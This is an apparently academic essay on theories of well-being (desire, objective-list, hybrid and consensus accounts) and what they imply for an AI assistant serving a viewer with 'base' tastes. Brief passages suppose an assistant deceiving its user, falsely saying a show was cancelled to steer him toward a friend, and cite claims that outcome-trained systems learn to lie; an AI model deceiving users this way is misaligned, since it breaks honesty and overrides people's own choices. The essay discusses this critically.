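Suppose the man has two frustrated desires of intensity 3, for a total of −6, and also a desire of intensity 10 to have a negative total. If the total is −6, this last desire is satisfied, which raises the total to +4. But at +4 the desire is no longer satisfied, so the total falls below zero again. Heathwood replies that such desires cause the contradiction, not his theory of welfare. The same contradiction arises, without any mention of welfare, if someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied.

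Bad effects may well explain why many base desires are bad for the people who have them. If watching the humiliations made the viewer contemptuous of his friends, and he lost them, the shows would probably be bad for him overall. But the case as described includes no such losses. Heathwood recognizes that this reply doesn't cover every case. He asks readers to imagine Moore's indulger without boredom, loneliness, shame or disease, and agrees that a desire theorist must then call him very well off.

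### A life can be bad in other ways and still be good for the person

Heathwood thinks this is the right verdict, and that it looks absurd only because Moore's example combines several claims. Moore's complaint, adapted to desires, is that the theory implies that a world of perpetual indulgence would be a very good one, that everyone ought to work to bring it about, and that the people in it would be very well off. A theory of welfare implies only the last. We also need a principle for deriving a world's value from the welfare of individuals to say how good the world is, and a theory of right action to say what anyone ought to do.

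People also care about more in a life than welfare, including whether it shows virtue, dignity and achievement. Heathwood is willing to say that the indulger is well off and getting just what he wants, but that "his life is pathetic" and what he does is degrading. Heathwood would not wish such a life on anyone. He allows that there may be a necessary connection between bestiality and a loss of dignity. On his account, the desire would then be defective in itself, but not as a source of welfare.

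He makes the same argument about the terrorist, and it works very well there. A successful terrorist outrages people partly because such a horrible man is doing so well. If his successes did him no good, there would be less injustice to be angry about.

The grass counter is a harder case because it isn't obvious what "pointless" means. Heathwood thinks the charge makes most sense if it means that counting grass lacks excellence. It can't mean that counting fails to achieve its purpose, because the man wants to count for its own sake. It can't mean that counting is morally neutral either, since playing the piano and climbing rocks are morally neutral and few people would call them pointless. Fun doesn't distinguish those activities from counting grass, which can be fun too. Heathwood agrees that the lack of excellence makes the man's life worse, but not that it lowers his welfare, and adds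 that we could harm him by refusing to let him count.

Heathwood tests the idea on merely mediocre tastes by imagining twins in a dentist's waiting room. One is listening to the elevator music and the other to a Mozart piano concerto on his headphones. Each wants and enjoys what he is hearing as much as the other does. Even if Mozart is more worthy of desire, Heathwood sees no reason to think that the twin listening to elevator music is worse off during that hour.

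We can give the viewer a twin who spends the same hour watching a nature documentary, which he wants and enjoys just as much. It does seem hard to say that the viewer has harmed himself if he does this for one evening, but easier if he does it every evening for forty years. Heathwood similarly notices that throwing a ball against a wall, a pointless activity, is quaint for an afternoon but pathetic for a lifetime.

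This difference may weaken the critics' case. If a lifetime of ball-throwing is objectionable because it leaves out other goods, such as friendship and learning, each throw may still be good for the thrower. The missing goods would be a problem for the informed-preference view if friendship could be good for someone who would never want it, but that is a separate argument and does not support premise 3. Harsanyi would resist it anyway, because he thinks friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy one another's company. The argument also has little force in the case of the viewer, who already has friends.

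Critics can answer by asking what we want for people we love. Most parents would be sorry, for her sake, to learn that their grown daughter spends her evenings as the viewer does. Heathwood explains this by saying that we want the people we love to be good and to achieve worthwhile things, as well as to be well off. This is plausible for honesty, which parents may want in a daughter even when it makes her worse off, partly because other people depend on it. It is less plausible for dignity, because if the daughter's taste for humiliation hurts nobody, it isn't clear whom the parents could be sorry for except her.

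So Heathwood has given another explanation of the reaction behind premise 3 without showing that the premise is false. Someone who thinks dignity is part of welfare and someone who puts it on a separate scale can agree about everything else in the viewer's life. Heathwood denies that his concept of welfare is so narrow that no objection could count against it. Welfare in his sense still gives people reasons to act, and he says the simple theory he is defending is probably false because of a different objection, about desires for remote things that never affect the person.

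Heathwood also makes a concession. The viewer has a reason to pursue what is good for him, but whether anyone else has a reason to promote it depends, Heathwood thinks, on how good the resulting state of affairs would be. This may depend on whether people deserve their welfare, and perhaps on whether it has a "non-base and non-pointless source". The same is true of an assistant's reasons, so designers who accept Heathwood's account of the viewer's good might still need a view about which sources are base before deciding what the assistant should do for him.

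### Only genuine attraction counts

Heathwood's later paper gives a better answer to the case of the man with the radios by narrowing the range of desires that count towards welfare. It separates two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, wanting something means being disposed to try to get it, so whatever people do voluntarily is what they most wanted to do. In the other sense, wanting something means finding it attractive, feeling some enthusiasm for it and looking forward to it with pleasure.

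The philosopher Justin Gosling gives an example of wanting to do something in one sense but not the other. After a morning's work he longs to go for a walk in the country, but a note arrives from a depressed friend, and he goes with a sinking heart to sit with the friend. Since he goes freely, he wants to go in the behavioural sense. But he could truthfully say that he doesn't want to go at all, because nothing about the visit attracts him.

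Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on welfare. Suppose two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one pretends to be full so that the other can have it. He never regrets this, so in the behavioural sense he got what he most wanted, and a theory that counted such desires would imply that he had acted in his own best interest. But he made a sacrifice, because the pizza was what attracted him. Similarly, a smoker who gives up for a month wants above all not to smoke, and he succeeds every day, but the month is miserable because the next cigarette is what attracts him.

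On this version, turning on radios doesn't benefit Quinn's man unless something about it appeals to him. This version also gives a second answer about the self-punisher. Kraut conceded that in any ordinary sense the man doesn't want to punish himself, but thought that a desire theorist had to count everything people voluntarily seek. Under Heathwood's restriction, the theorist doesn't have to count all of it.

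The distinction helps much less with base desires, which are not among the problems Heathwood uses it to solve. Porky is enthusiastic about the pigs, and the viewer looks forward to his programmes and enjoys them. Heathwood would probably treat both cases as he treats that of Parfit's drug addict, who wakes each day wanting a harmless and freely available dose. If the addict takes the drug without enthusiasm, he gains nothing from it. If the drug really appeals to him and has no bad effects, Heathwood thinks that giving it to him is like introducing a friend to a new food or hobby, and benefits him even if he wishes he weren't addicted.

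The distinction matters for the evidence an assistant collects. A second viewer might pick humiliations every night because he can't stop himself, and feel nothing when they start. His log of choices could be identical to the first viewer's, although on Heathwood's account only the first viewer benefits. Heathwood observes that economists have favoured the behavioural sense partly because choices are easier to measure than attraction, but replies that ease of measurement is no evidence that a theory of welfare is true. An assistant could tell the two men apart by asking how they felt about their evenings. This would improve its estimate of what attracts the first man, but give it no evidence that his attraction is misplaced.

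### Disgust and snobbery

Some defenders explain premise 3 away as a prejudice. Bestiality disgusts most people, but Heathwood warns that disgust is not a good reason to condemn something. He thinks it is a reason to be especially careful and to reconsider the matter calmly. He grants that people may still disapprove of the indulger's life afterwards, so he relies on the other scales and not on disgust alone.

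Disgust can't explain every case. Nobody finds counting blades of grass revolting, yet many people feel that the grass counter is wasting his life. Staged humiliation may make some people wince, but the usual complaint is that enjoying other people's embarrassment is degrading, and a person can believe this without feeling disgusted.

Class prejudice is a more serious worry in the viewer's case, because cheap television is easy to look down on. The examples in this debate tend to compare something cheap and common with something expensive, such as elevator music with Mozart, or mashed potatoes with fine cooking. Heathwood mentions that a person who will never be able to afford concerts and fancy dinners is probably better off not acquiring a taste for them. If developers asked a few hundred educated raters which pleasures were worth having, the answers might easily reflect the raters' social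 attitudes as well as any insight.

One way to check for snobbery is to change the setting and keep the content. Suppose the humiliations took place at a grand opera house, with an orchestra and expensive tickets, and the audience enjoyed exactly what the viewer enjoys. Critics who object only to the television version are probably being snobbish. Some would object to both, and their objection would need a different answer. The check can expose a bad reason for accepting premise 3, but the premise might still be true.

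### Leaving out antisocial preferences

Several preference theorists refuse to count some desires, which might seem to deal with base ones. Harsanyi, as Fumagalli quotes him, proposed to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". If he meant that satisfying these preferences does people no good, then he accepted a version of premise 3, and his claim that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of their good has an exception. If he meant only that other people need not help to satisfy them, he conceded nothing about welfare.

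Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi wanted to leave such preferences out of individual welfare or only out of social utility, the total that a utilitarian tries to increase. The second reading fits better with the rest of what Harsanyi wrote. He makes the exclusion in an essay on morality, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), and ends the essay by claiming that his theory covers the "interpersonal aspects of morality". His stated reason is that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt somebody else. That gives a bystander a reason not to help a sadist, even if hurting people would make the sadist's life go very well. The later essay *A preference-based theory of well-being and a rule-utilitarian theory of morality* (Harsanyi, 1998) treats having a good life from one's own point of view and having a good life from a moral point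 of view as separate problems.

Ng, in a reply to Harsanyi, argues that when concern for others, whether malicious or altruistic, makes people's preferences differ from their welfare, social evaluation should go by their welfare. He calls this concern "non-affective", which suggests that pleasure in another person's misfortune would still count as part of one's own welfare. Fumagalli notes that some philosophers reject all moral exclusions from a theory of welfare because they think what is good for someone is different from what is morally good.

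Sen and Williams make a related point about rights. In their example, Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They deny that the greater strength of the second desire must give it more moral importance, because what Ms B reads is her own business. A rule based on this idea would discount the neighbours' wish that the viewer stop watching humiliations, however strongly they disapprove, and would count his wish to continue, because it concerns how he spends his own evening.

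Russell applies Harsanyi's exclusion to machines in *Human Compatible*. He writes a person's overall utility as their own well-being plus the well-being of others multiplied by how much the person cares about them. For Alice and Bob, this gives

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + c × w(Bob)

where w is the well-being each has apart from any feelings about the other. If c is positive, Alice is pleased when Bob does well. If c is negative, she is pleased when he does badly. Suppose her own well-being is 5, c is −0.5, and Bob's well-being falls from 10 to 4. Her utility rises from 0 to 3, so a machine that served her preferences would have some reason to hurt Bob. Russell follows Harsanyi in thinking that designers may have to tilt the machine against preferences of this kind. If the machine treats c as zero, Alice's utility is 5 whatever happens to Bob, and her malice gives it no reason to harm him.

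Russell sees that envy and pride cause trouble for such a rule. Someone who wants to be better off than the neighbours also gains when the neighbours lose, so this wish has the same effect in the equation as malice. It is also far more common than malice, and he leaves open what a machine should do about it.

Setting c to zero is a decision about what the machine will do for Alice when Bob is also affected. It does not change what she wants, and it is not evidence that Bob's fall would not benefit her. A designer could believe that malice greatly benefits malicious people and still set c to zero to protect their victims.

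Removing malice doesn't change the viewer's utility. He knows that the performers are willing and unharmed, and he likes the spectacle without wanting them to be worse off, so c is already zero. If he enjoyed the shows only because he believed that the performers were really suffering, his desire would be malicious and Russell's machine could discount it. The rule doesn't affect the grass counter either, whose hobby involves nobody else. To exclude these desires, Harsanyi would have to add "degrading" and "pointless" to "antisocial", and he could not decide which desires those words cover by asking who gets hurt.

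## Accounts that add or substitute a standard of worth

Anyone who wants to exclude the viewer's taste for humiliation or the grass counter's hobby from that person's good needs a way to tell what is worth wanting. Some philosophers hold that a person's good depends on worth instead of desire, and others require both. Several proposals in AI research also appeal to standards that don't depend on what people want, but most of these are standards for how a machine should behave, and they leave open what makes a person's life go well.

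### What goes on the lists

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. He doesn't derive them from facts about human nature or from what people want. He thinks that anyone who has wondered whether something is true can see that knowledge is worth having. He also argues that denying this is self-defeating, because a person who seriously argues that knowledge is worthless must think that this truth is worth knowing. He has no similar argument for play or religion.

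Other list theorists rely more openly on judgments about cases. Brad Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake. Intuitively, getting the mud does this person no good. Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, lists nearly the same goods, supports them by appeal to people's considered judgments, and does not look for an underlying feature they share. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He suggests that knowledge may not need its own entry, because when it seems to benefit someone, the benefit may instead come from reaching a goal of inquiry or exercising an intellectual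 virtue.

Richard Arneson first defended preference satisfaction as the measure of welfare. He later adopted an objective list account, holding that a person's attitudes are neither necessary nor sufficient for something to be good for them. *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* is explicitly about the life that is best for a person, not the morally best life.

Hooker, Rice and Fletcher all include pleasure on their lists, which is awkward for anyone who turned to a list to deal with base desires. The viewer enjoys his programmes very much, so on these lists his evenings are good for him in at least one way. A list theorist who wants to deny this must restrict which pleasures count or add a separate entry for bad pleasures. Fletcher could argue that the programmes erode the viewer's self-respect, but that is a claim about their effects on this particular man, and it may be false.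 Lists do better with desires that bring no enjoyment. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, discusses Richard Kraut's icicle fanatic, who spends his winters with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks, knocking down as many icicles as he can before they melt. If he gets no pleasure from this, it is not good for him under any of the usual entries, except perhaps achievement.

Perfectionists try to explain why the entries on a list of goods belong together. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argues that a good life develops human nature to a high degree. He defines human nature as the properties essential to human beings as living things, and he derives three goods from it, roughly physical fitness, knowledge and success in carrying out complex plans. He rightly avoids defining human nature by what is distinctive of humans, because some behavior that appears to be unique to humans, such as humiliating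 others for paid entertainment, is not worth developing.

Hurka's account counts against the viewer's evenings because they exercise few of his powers, but it counts equally against a hot bath or a nature documentary watched half asleep. It therefore faults the evenings for idleness, rather than for the baseness that the critics objected to. It is also uncertain whether perfectionism is a theory of a person's good at all. Hurka presents it as an account of what makes a life good, and avoids saying that perfection is good *for* the person. Haybron, in *Well-Being and Virtue*, doubts that perfectionism can be sustained as an account of well-being. We can admire a scientist who developed her powers to the limit and still think that her life went badly for her.

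Amartya Sen developed the capability approach partly because deprived people learn to want little. He assesses how someone is doing by what they can actually do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. He leaves the choice of capabilities to public discussion rather than fixing a list. Martha Nussbaum lists ten that she argues a life worthy of human dignity requires: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

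On Nussbaum's account, the woman from the village where girls left school at twelve lacks an important capability whether or not she wants to study. The viewer, however, lacks nothing on Nussbaum's list. He could have done many other things with his evening, and Nussbaum wants governments to secure people's opportunities and let each person decide how to use them. Someone with plenty of food, for example, remains free to fast. Nussbaum's entry on affiliation mentions protection from humiliation, but that would concern the performers, who have chosen the work.

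### Why these entries and no others

Critics often complain that a list is arbitrary, because nothing explains why it contains friendship but not, say, fame. Fletcher answers by distinguishing enumerative theories of well-being, which specify which things are good for people, from explanatory theories, which specify what makes those things good for them. The Ten Commandments, for example, enumerate wrong actions, whereas divine-command theory explains what makes an action wrong. Lists are enumerative, and so is hedonism, which Fletcher regards as a list with one entry. Desire theories are explanatory.

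He then points out that every theory reaches a point where it can't explain any further. Hedonists can say little about why pleasure is good for people, and desire theorists can say no more about why getting what we want is good for us. So the lack of a deeper justification isn't a special fault of list theories.

That seems right, but a desire theorist leaves one claim unexplained and Fletcher leaves six. A single principle also helps with new cases. If somebody invents a pastime, a desire theorist knows how to find out whether it is good for the people who take it up, while a list theorist may have to make another judgment. Fletcher also leaves open how much each good on his list matters, and an AI assistant would need to know this to choose between an evening with more pleasure and one with more friendship.

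He does offer a way to test the entries. To see whether something is missing, we imagine two people who have the same goods, give one of them the new item, and consider whether that person is better off. To see whether an entry should go, we give one of them more of it and consider whether they still seem equally well off. We then check whether the new item merely leads to other goods or is already covered by an existing entry.

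We can run this test on the viewer and his documentary-watching twin if we give them the same friends, achievements and amount of pleasure. Someone who thinks the twin is better off has some evidence for adding dignity to the list, and Heathwood, who would disagree, has evidence for leaving it out. Fletcher himself says the tests yield only defeasible evidence. List theorists have to state exactly what they are claiming in order to use them, but in disputed cases people will rely on the judgments they already held.

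### Requiring both desire and worth

A list of goods that includes knowledge implies that a person benefits from learning things that bore him, which violates the resonance requirement. Fletcher's partial answer is that all six goods on his list include a favourable attitude. Nobody can have a friend without feeling affection, for example, or achieve something without aiming at it. Anyone who has these goods is therefore already engaged with part of their life. But Fletcher accepts that a gap remains. His example is an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels pleasure anyway, it is good for him even though he does not want it.

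Defenders of mixed accounts close this gap by making the person's attitude a condition of the benefit. In the usual structure, which Woodard calls the joint necessity model, a thing is part of someone's well-being if and only if, and because, the person is subjectively engaged with it and it is objectively good. The unmusical man gains nothing from symphonies because he isn't engaged with them, and the viewer gains nothing from watching humiliations if they have no worth.

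Parfit suggested a view of this kind at the end of Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons*, "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best". He noted that some hedonists ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who neither enjoyed nor wanted it, decide that it would not, and conclude that all the value must lie in the enjoyment. Parfit replied that this assumes that the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts. What is good for someone might be to have knowledge, engage in rational activity, love and be loved, and be aware of beauty, while strongly wanting these things, even if neither the goods nor the wanting has much value alone.

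Robert Adams, in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), says that well-being consists in "enjoyment of the excellent". He explains excellence as a kind of resemblance to God, which accounts for what makes things worth enjoying, but only for readers who share his theism. On Shelly Kagan's version in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009), which doesn't need the theology, a person is well off if and only if they have objective goods in their life and take pleasure in having them.

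Both philosophers think much remains unsettled. Adams describes someone who swims the English Channel and is cold, tired and anxious for most of the crossing. If she savours the achievement afterwards, he counts it as something she enjoys in her life, so the enjoyment needn't come at the same time as the good. The case is less clear if she first takes pleasure in it thirty years later. Kagan also considers whether the good has to cause the enjoyment in the right way, since a novelist who has written an excellent book may enjoy only its sales.

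Joseph Raz and Richard Kraut use desire where Adams and Kagan use enjoyment. For Raz, well-being consists mainly of success in pursuing worthwhile goals. His argument for including worth starts from the person's own point of view. People take up goals because they believe them to be worthwhile, so someone who succeeds at a worthless goal has made a mistake in the reasoning that led him to it, even though he got what he was after. This is persuasive about a man who devotes his life to knocking down icicles because he thinks it important, but less so about the viewer, who may watch his programmes because he likes them, without believing that they are worthwhile.

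Mixed accounts can't add to a person's goods when deprivation has left her desiring too little. If the village woman has no wish to study and would not enjoy it, then studying is not good for her on a mixed account either, however worthwhile it is. Adding worth as a second condition can only remove things from the set of goods that her desires pick out. A pure list or the capability approach can add to that set.

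### A worked example with invented numbers

The ways of combining desire with worth give different advice. For example, suppose the viewer's desire to watch tonight's humiliation show has a strength of 6 and his desire to spend the evening with a friend has a strength of 4. Suppose also that on some standard the show has a worth of 0.1 and the friendship a worth of 1.

| How worth enters | Humiliation show | Evening with a friend |
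|---|---|---|
| Not at all (desire alone) | 6 | 4 |
| As a filter, with a pass mark of 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| As a multiplier | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| As a multiplier, if the show's worth is −0.5 | 6 × −0.5 = −3 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| As a sum plus a product | 6 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 6.7 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 |

With a filter, the ranking depends on where we set the pass mark. If we lowered it to 0.05, the show would pass, count at its full strength of 6, and rank above the friend. With a multiplier, the show's score would change gradually with its worth instead of jumping at a pass mark. The show would rank above the friend only if its worth rose above two thirds, or if the viewer's desire for it rose above 40.

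The filter and the multiplier both favour the friend, but they differ when no friend is free. On the filter, watching the show is no better for the viewer than sitting in front of a blank screen. On the multiplier, it is slightly better, by 0.6. So a critic who accepts the multiplier and thinks humiliations have even a little worth cannot claim that satisfying this desire does the viewer no good.

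If worth can be negative, the show makes him worse off than the blank screen does, and an assistant with nothing else to offer should leave the television off. The harm also grows with the desire. At a strength of 10, the score would be −5. This would suit a list theorist who follows Parfit in counting sadistic pleasure as bad for the person who has it. But multiplication gives the wrong result when desire and worth are both negative. Suppose a man hates these shows, with a desire of −6, and his friends make him watch one. Since −6 × −0.5 is 3, the evening would be good for him, which is absurd. We would need a separate rule for aversions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most discussion has been of goods, with more interest in bads only recently, and Fletcher describes his own list as half a theory because it covers only goods.

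The account in the last row answers an objection to the joint necessity model that Woodard takes from Hooker. Ajay has had some success in worthwhile goals. Then he starts savouring a new drink each night before bed, or begins to have very pleasant dreams. Surely he is now a little better off, although he isn't pursuing anything worthwhile in either case. Hooker also thinks that a worthwhile achievement can benefit someone who never sought it. If Hooker is right on both counts, either condition is sufficient without the other.

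In defense of joint necessity, Kagan suggests that sensory pleasure may always be a way of enjoying the goodness of one's own body, and Adams thinks that nearly all enjoyment is enjoyment of something excellent, since physical pleasure is normally enjoyment of healthy life. The account can then count Ajay's drink as good for him, but it may also have to count watching the humiliations as good for the viewer, who may be enjoying a well-made show's suspense and comic timing. The more easily an enjoyment qualifies as enjoyment of something excellent, the fewer base desires the account excludes. Kagan also says that achievements that bring no pleasure may make a person's life go well without making the person well off, much as Heathwood puts dignity on a separate scale.

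Woodard himself suggests replacing joint necessity with a weaker idea, which he calls holism. How much enjoyment contributes depends on how good its object is, and how much the object contributes depends on how much the person enjoys it, but neither contribution falls to zero when the other is missing. One simple rule of this kind adds desire, worth and their product. A drink with a strength of 1 and no worth then gives Ajay a benefit of 1. The friend still scores higher than the show, by 9 to 6.7, but the show now counts as very good for the viewer. Anyone who adopts this rule to deal with Hooker's objection can therefore tell the assistant to suggest the friend, but can no longer say that the viewer's base desire is worthless to him.

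Heathwood raises a further objection to mixed accounts, which Woodard also discusses. Suppose we want to reward a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy hearing Miles Davis. Say her enjoyment would be 10 for Madonna and 3 for Davis, and the worth of the music is 0.2 and 1. Multiplying enjoyment by worth gives 2 for Madonna and 3 for Davis, so we should send her to hear Davis, which is a strange way to treat a friend. If we instead add enjoyment, worth and their product, Madonna scores 12.2 and Davis 7. Woodard concludes that mixed theories have too little in common to be accepted or rejected as a group. That is fair, but a version that gives enough weight to enjoyment to get the concert right will also tend to assign the viewer a high level of well-being.

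### How anyone could know what is worth wanting

Nobody has an instrument that can measure the worth of a humiliation show as 0.1. Perhaps our only evidence about worth is what people favour after careful thought. If so, a standard of worth might be considered a standard of preference. List theorists' arguments give this some support, since Rice bases his list on considered judgments and Fletcher's tests consist of asking people to make such judgments.

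One reply is that judging something to be worthwhile is different from wanting it. A woman can think learning Greek would be well worth her while and have no desire to do it, even on reflection. She can also think her neighbour's devotion to chess is worthwhile without having any preference about how he spends his time. The viewer might agree that his programmes are trash and still want to watch them. So an assistant that asked people what is worth wanting would collect different answers from one that asked them what they want. We learn about worth through judgments, but it doesn't follow that worth consists in them. Railton made a similar point about the recommendations of his fully informed adviser.

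These replies show that worth could be distinct from preference. They help a designer who has to supply a number less, because judgments of worth are hard to check against anything else. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) cites research in which irrelevant features of a situation swayed people's moral intuitions, and in which professional ethicists' intuitions differed little from everyone else's. Those findings concern morality, and intuitions about well-being could be steadier, but a designer would be rash to assume so. If Heathwood and his critics still disagree about the twins after years of thought, asking more philosophers is unlikely to settle the question.

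### Standards in proposals for AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a proposal he calls moral rightness, which is to give an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. This would spare the designers from choosing among theories when they can't tell which is right, but the result might be terrible for them. If only pleasure mattered morally, the right act might be to take everyone apart and rearrange the material into whatever produces the most pleasure.

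Bostrom therefore describes a less demanding proposal, moral permissibility, in which the AI would choose a morally permissible action that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (people's idealised wishes) favours. The two proposals no longer differ if morality always requires the best available act, because then the only permissible act is the best one, or one of several equally good ones.

Moral rightness and moral permissibility are both standards of right action. An AI with the goal of moral rightness might have to find out what is good for the viewer to know how to treat him, but Bostrom's proposal doesn't specify what that is. Under moral permissibility, worth might never matter. If playing a humiliation show wrongs nobody, the AI is permitted to play it, and humanity's extrapolated wishes determine whether it does.

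Kim and colleagues distinguish "mimetic" alignment, in which a machine imitates human behaviour or opinion, from "anchored" alignment, which ties its behaviour to intrinsic values. A mimetic machine is as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one is honest except where moral philosophers recognise an exception. They argue for anchoring on the grounds that purely descriptive premises cannot validly support a conclusion about what ought to happen. Even if few people tell the truth, it does not follow that lying is ethical. As an example of what can go wrong with imitation, they cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist and misogynistic language from people who tweeted at it.

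An informed-preference theorist can accept the point about logic and supply the missing premise that what people want when well informed is good for them. Kim and colleagues consider a cruder premise, that machines ought to have our values, and object that people cheat and don't want to have all the values they see in others. This is a good objection to copying people's conduct, but it has much less force against a claim about what is good for the person who has the preferences.

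Their examples of intrinsic values include health and happiness, which could appear on a list of goods, but the principles they develop in detail govern conduct. The first, generalisation, requires that a person could rationally believe their reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. A shoplifter who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone did the same, the shop would install better security. The other principles require respecting people's autonomy and, within those limits, maximising total utility.

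The viewer passes easily. If everyone who enjoyed the shows watched them, there would be more shows. The performers have consented, so he violates nobody's autonomy. On utility, Kim and colleagues suggest that if people generally prefer something, one might infer that it creates more utility for them, an inference they call useful but hardly foolproof. Their method therefore relies on preferences at the one point where it needs an account of a person's good.

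In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions propose making human flourishing a technical target. They compare most work on alignment to a psychology that studies only illness. A system can avoid every listed harm and still flatter its users, and people may well prefer flattery to the truth. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to track whether users gain autonomy, skill and connection to others, whether they move from impulsive desires to reflective ones, and whether they can later do for themselves what the system helped them do.

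This does have the content of a theory of a person's good. But Laukkonen and colleagues set out hedonic, desire-based, objective-list and perfectionist theories and decline to choose among them, because they think the elements support one another. Virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but it gives no guidance when a life has some of the elements and lacks others. This seems to be the viewer's situation, since his evenings bring plenty of pleasure and satisfied desire but not much virtue. Laukkonen and colleagues would leave the decision to him. They want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that people choose for themselves what a system should help them become, and they worry that a system with hidden values would be paternalistic. If the viewer has thought about it and chosen a life with humiliations in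 it, his assistant has no independent standard for disagreeing.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, are more willing to overrule what people want. They argue that developers should stop aiming at aggregated human preferences and train every system to meet a non-negotiable minimum standard. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how the system may pursue that objective, and it may not assert falsehoods even when doing so would make it more competent. Kazeev and Phan chose these four because each can be judged by something other than approval: accuracy by reality, competence by results, honesty by the system's own probabilities, and lawfulness by whether rules are applied predictably and impersonally.

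The floor rules out some very common preferences. In surveys from Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections was common or extremely widespread, and on Kazeev and Phan's view an assistant should not help to arrange this. A young man who gets a post through his uncle may be much better off, while the appointment harms the other applicants and public institutions, so the restriction has little to do with the user's own good.

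Kazeev and Phan acknowledge this limit, calling the floor an "objectivity of means, not of ends", because accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. Competence is judged against whatever goal the user has. Where people disagree about values and no external benchmark settles it, they want systems to adapt to the user or present a range of reasonable views. The viewer's choice of what to watch in the evening presumably falls into this category. An assistant could therefore meet the floor, by giving him accurate listings and obeying the law, while still finding him the kind of humiliation he likes to watch.

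The floor would still matter if designers did adopt a standard of worth. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system trained only on good outcomes would learn to lie to people when lying improves outcomes. An assistant that gave friendship a worth of 1 and humiliation 0.1 might falsely tell the viewer that tonight's show had been cancelled, and add that his friend was free for dinner. The honesty constraint forbids the lie, however much good the dinner would do him, but lets the assistant say that his friend is free.

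## Accounts that rely on agreed standards instead of a theory of the good

Under Kazeev and Phan's floor, developers leave people's goals alone and enforce only a minimum. Other writers on alignment want to settle much more than this by agreement. They expect people to keep disagreeing about what is worth wanting, so they think a designer who builds in one theory of a person's good will impose it on many users who reject it. They would rather have assistants follow standards that those users could fairly agree on, even if the users would defend them for quite different reasons.

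### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel thinks it is a mistake to look for the true moral theory and put it into machines. He argues that every major candidate in Western philosophy either gives strongly counterintuitive advice in some known cases or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory could not reliably convince everyone else. On this point he relies on Rawls, who held that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live, however much evidence and argument they share. Developers who built powerful AI around a single doctrine would be forcing it on everyone who disagreed, and Gabriel warns that this could lead to domination.

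He makes this argument about morality, and believes people disagree less about well-being. But neither side in the dispute over the twins in the dentist's waiting room seems unreasonable, so the argument applies there too.

Gabriel's alternative is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. Some support human rights because they think human life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. They can all oppose torture without settling which justification for rights is correct. A priest and a hedonist might also agree that an assistant mustn't lie to the viewer about what is on television.

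Human rights are one possible source of such principles, since Gabriel finds support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Rights against interference have the widest support but only rule out certain actions. Rights to goods such as education give designers more guidance but have less support. Neither kind helps much with the viewer's evening, because the show violates no one's rights and the viewer has no right to a better one.

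Another method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which we imagine people choosing principles for AI without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and a ban on actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to choose some human control and special concern for the worst off. People behind the veil don't know whether they will love or despise staged humiliations, so they would probably let everyone choose their own programmes. But they also don't know their own views about what is worth watching, so their choice is no evidence about whether the humiliations are base.

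Designers could also combine people's actual views by voting or some other rule. Gabriel points out that individual views are often inconsistent, and that Kenneth Arrow and later theorists proved that any rule for combining rankings must violate some very mild conditions. A simpler problem is that most voters might find the viewer's programmes degrading and vote to stop assistants from playing them, which looks very like the imposition Gabriel wanted to avoid. So the choice of procedure can decide the outcome, and people may disagree about procedures as well.

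It isn't clear how much agreement there is to build on. Gabriel cites a review of 84 ethical codes for AI, which found that the codes converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed substantially over what these words mean. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found something similar among the public. They analysed instructions that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value came up in more than a quarter of the answers. Some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

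These percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement. The respondents wrote only two to five sentences each, and someone who didn't mention honesty may have been thinking about other things. People's opposite requests are stronger evidence of disagreement. Some wanted strict guardrails and others wanted none, and some wanted an AI to behave like a human while others didn't. A rule about the viewer's programmes would be a guardrail, so it falls in one of the areas where people disagree most directly.

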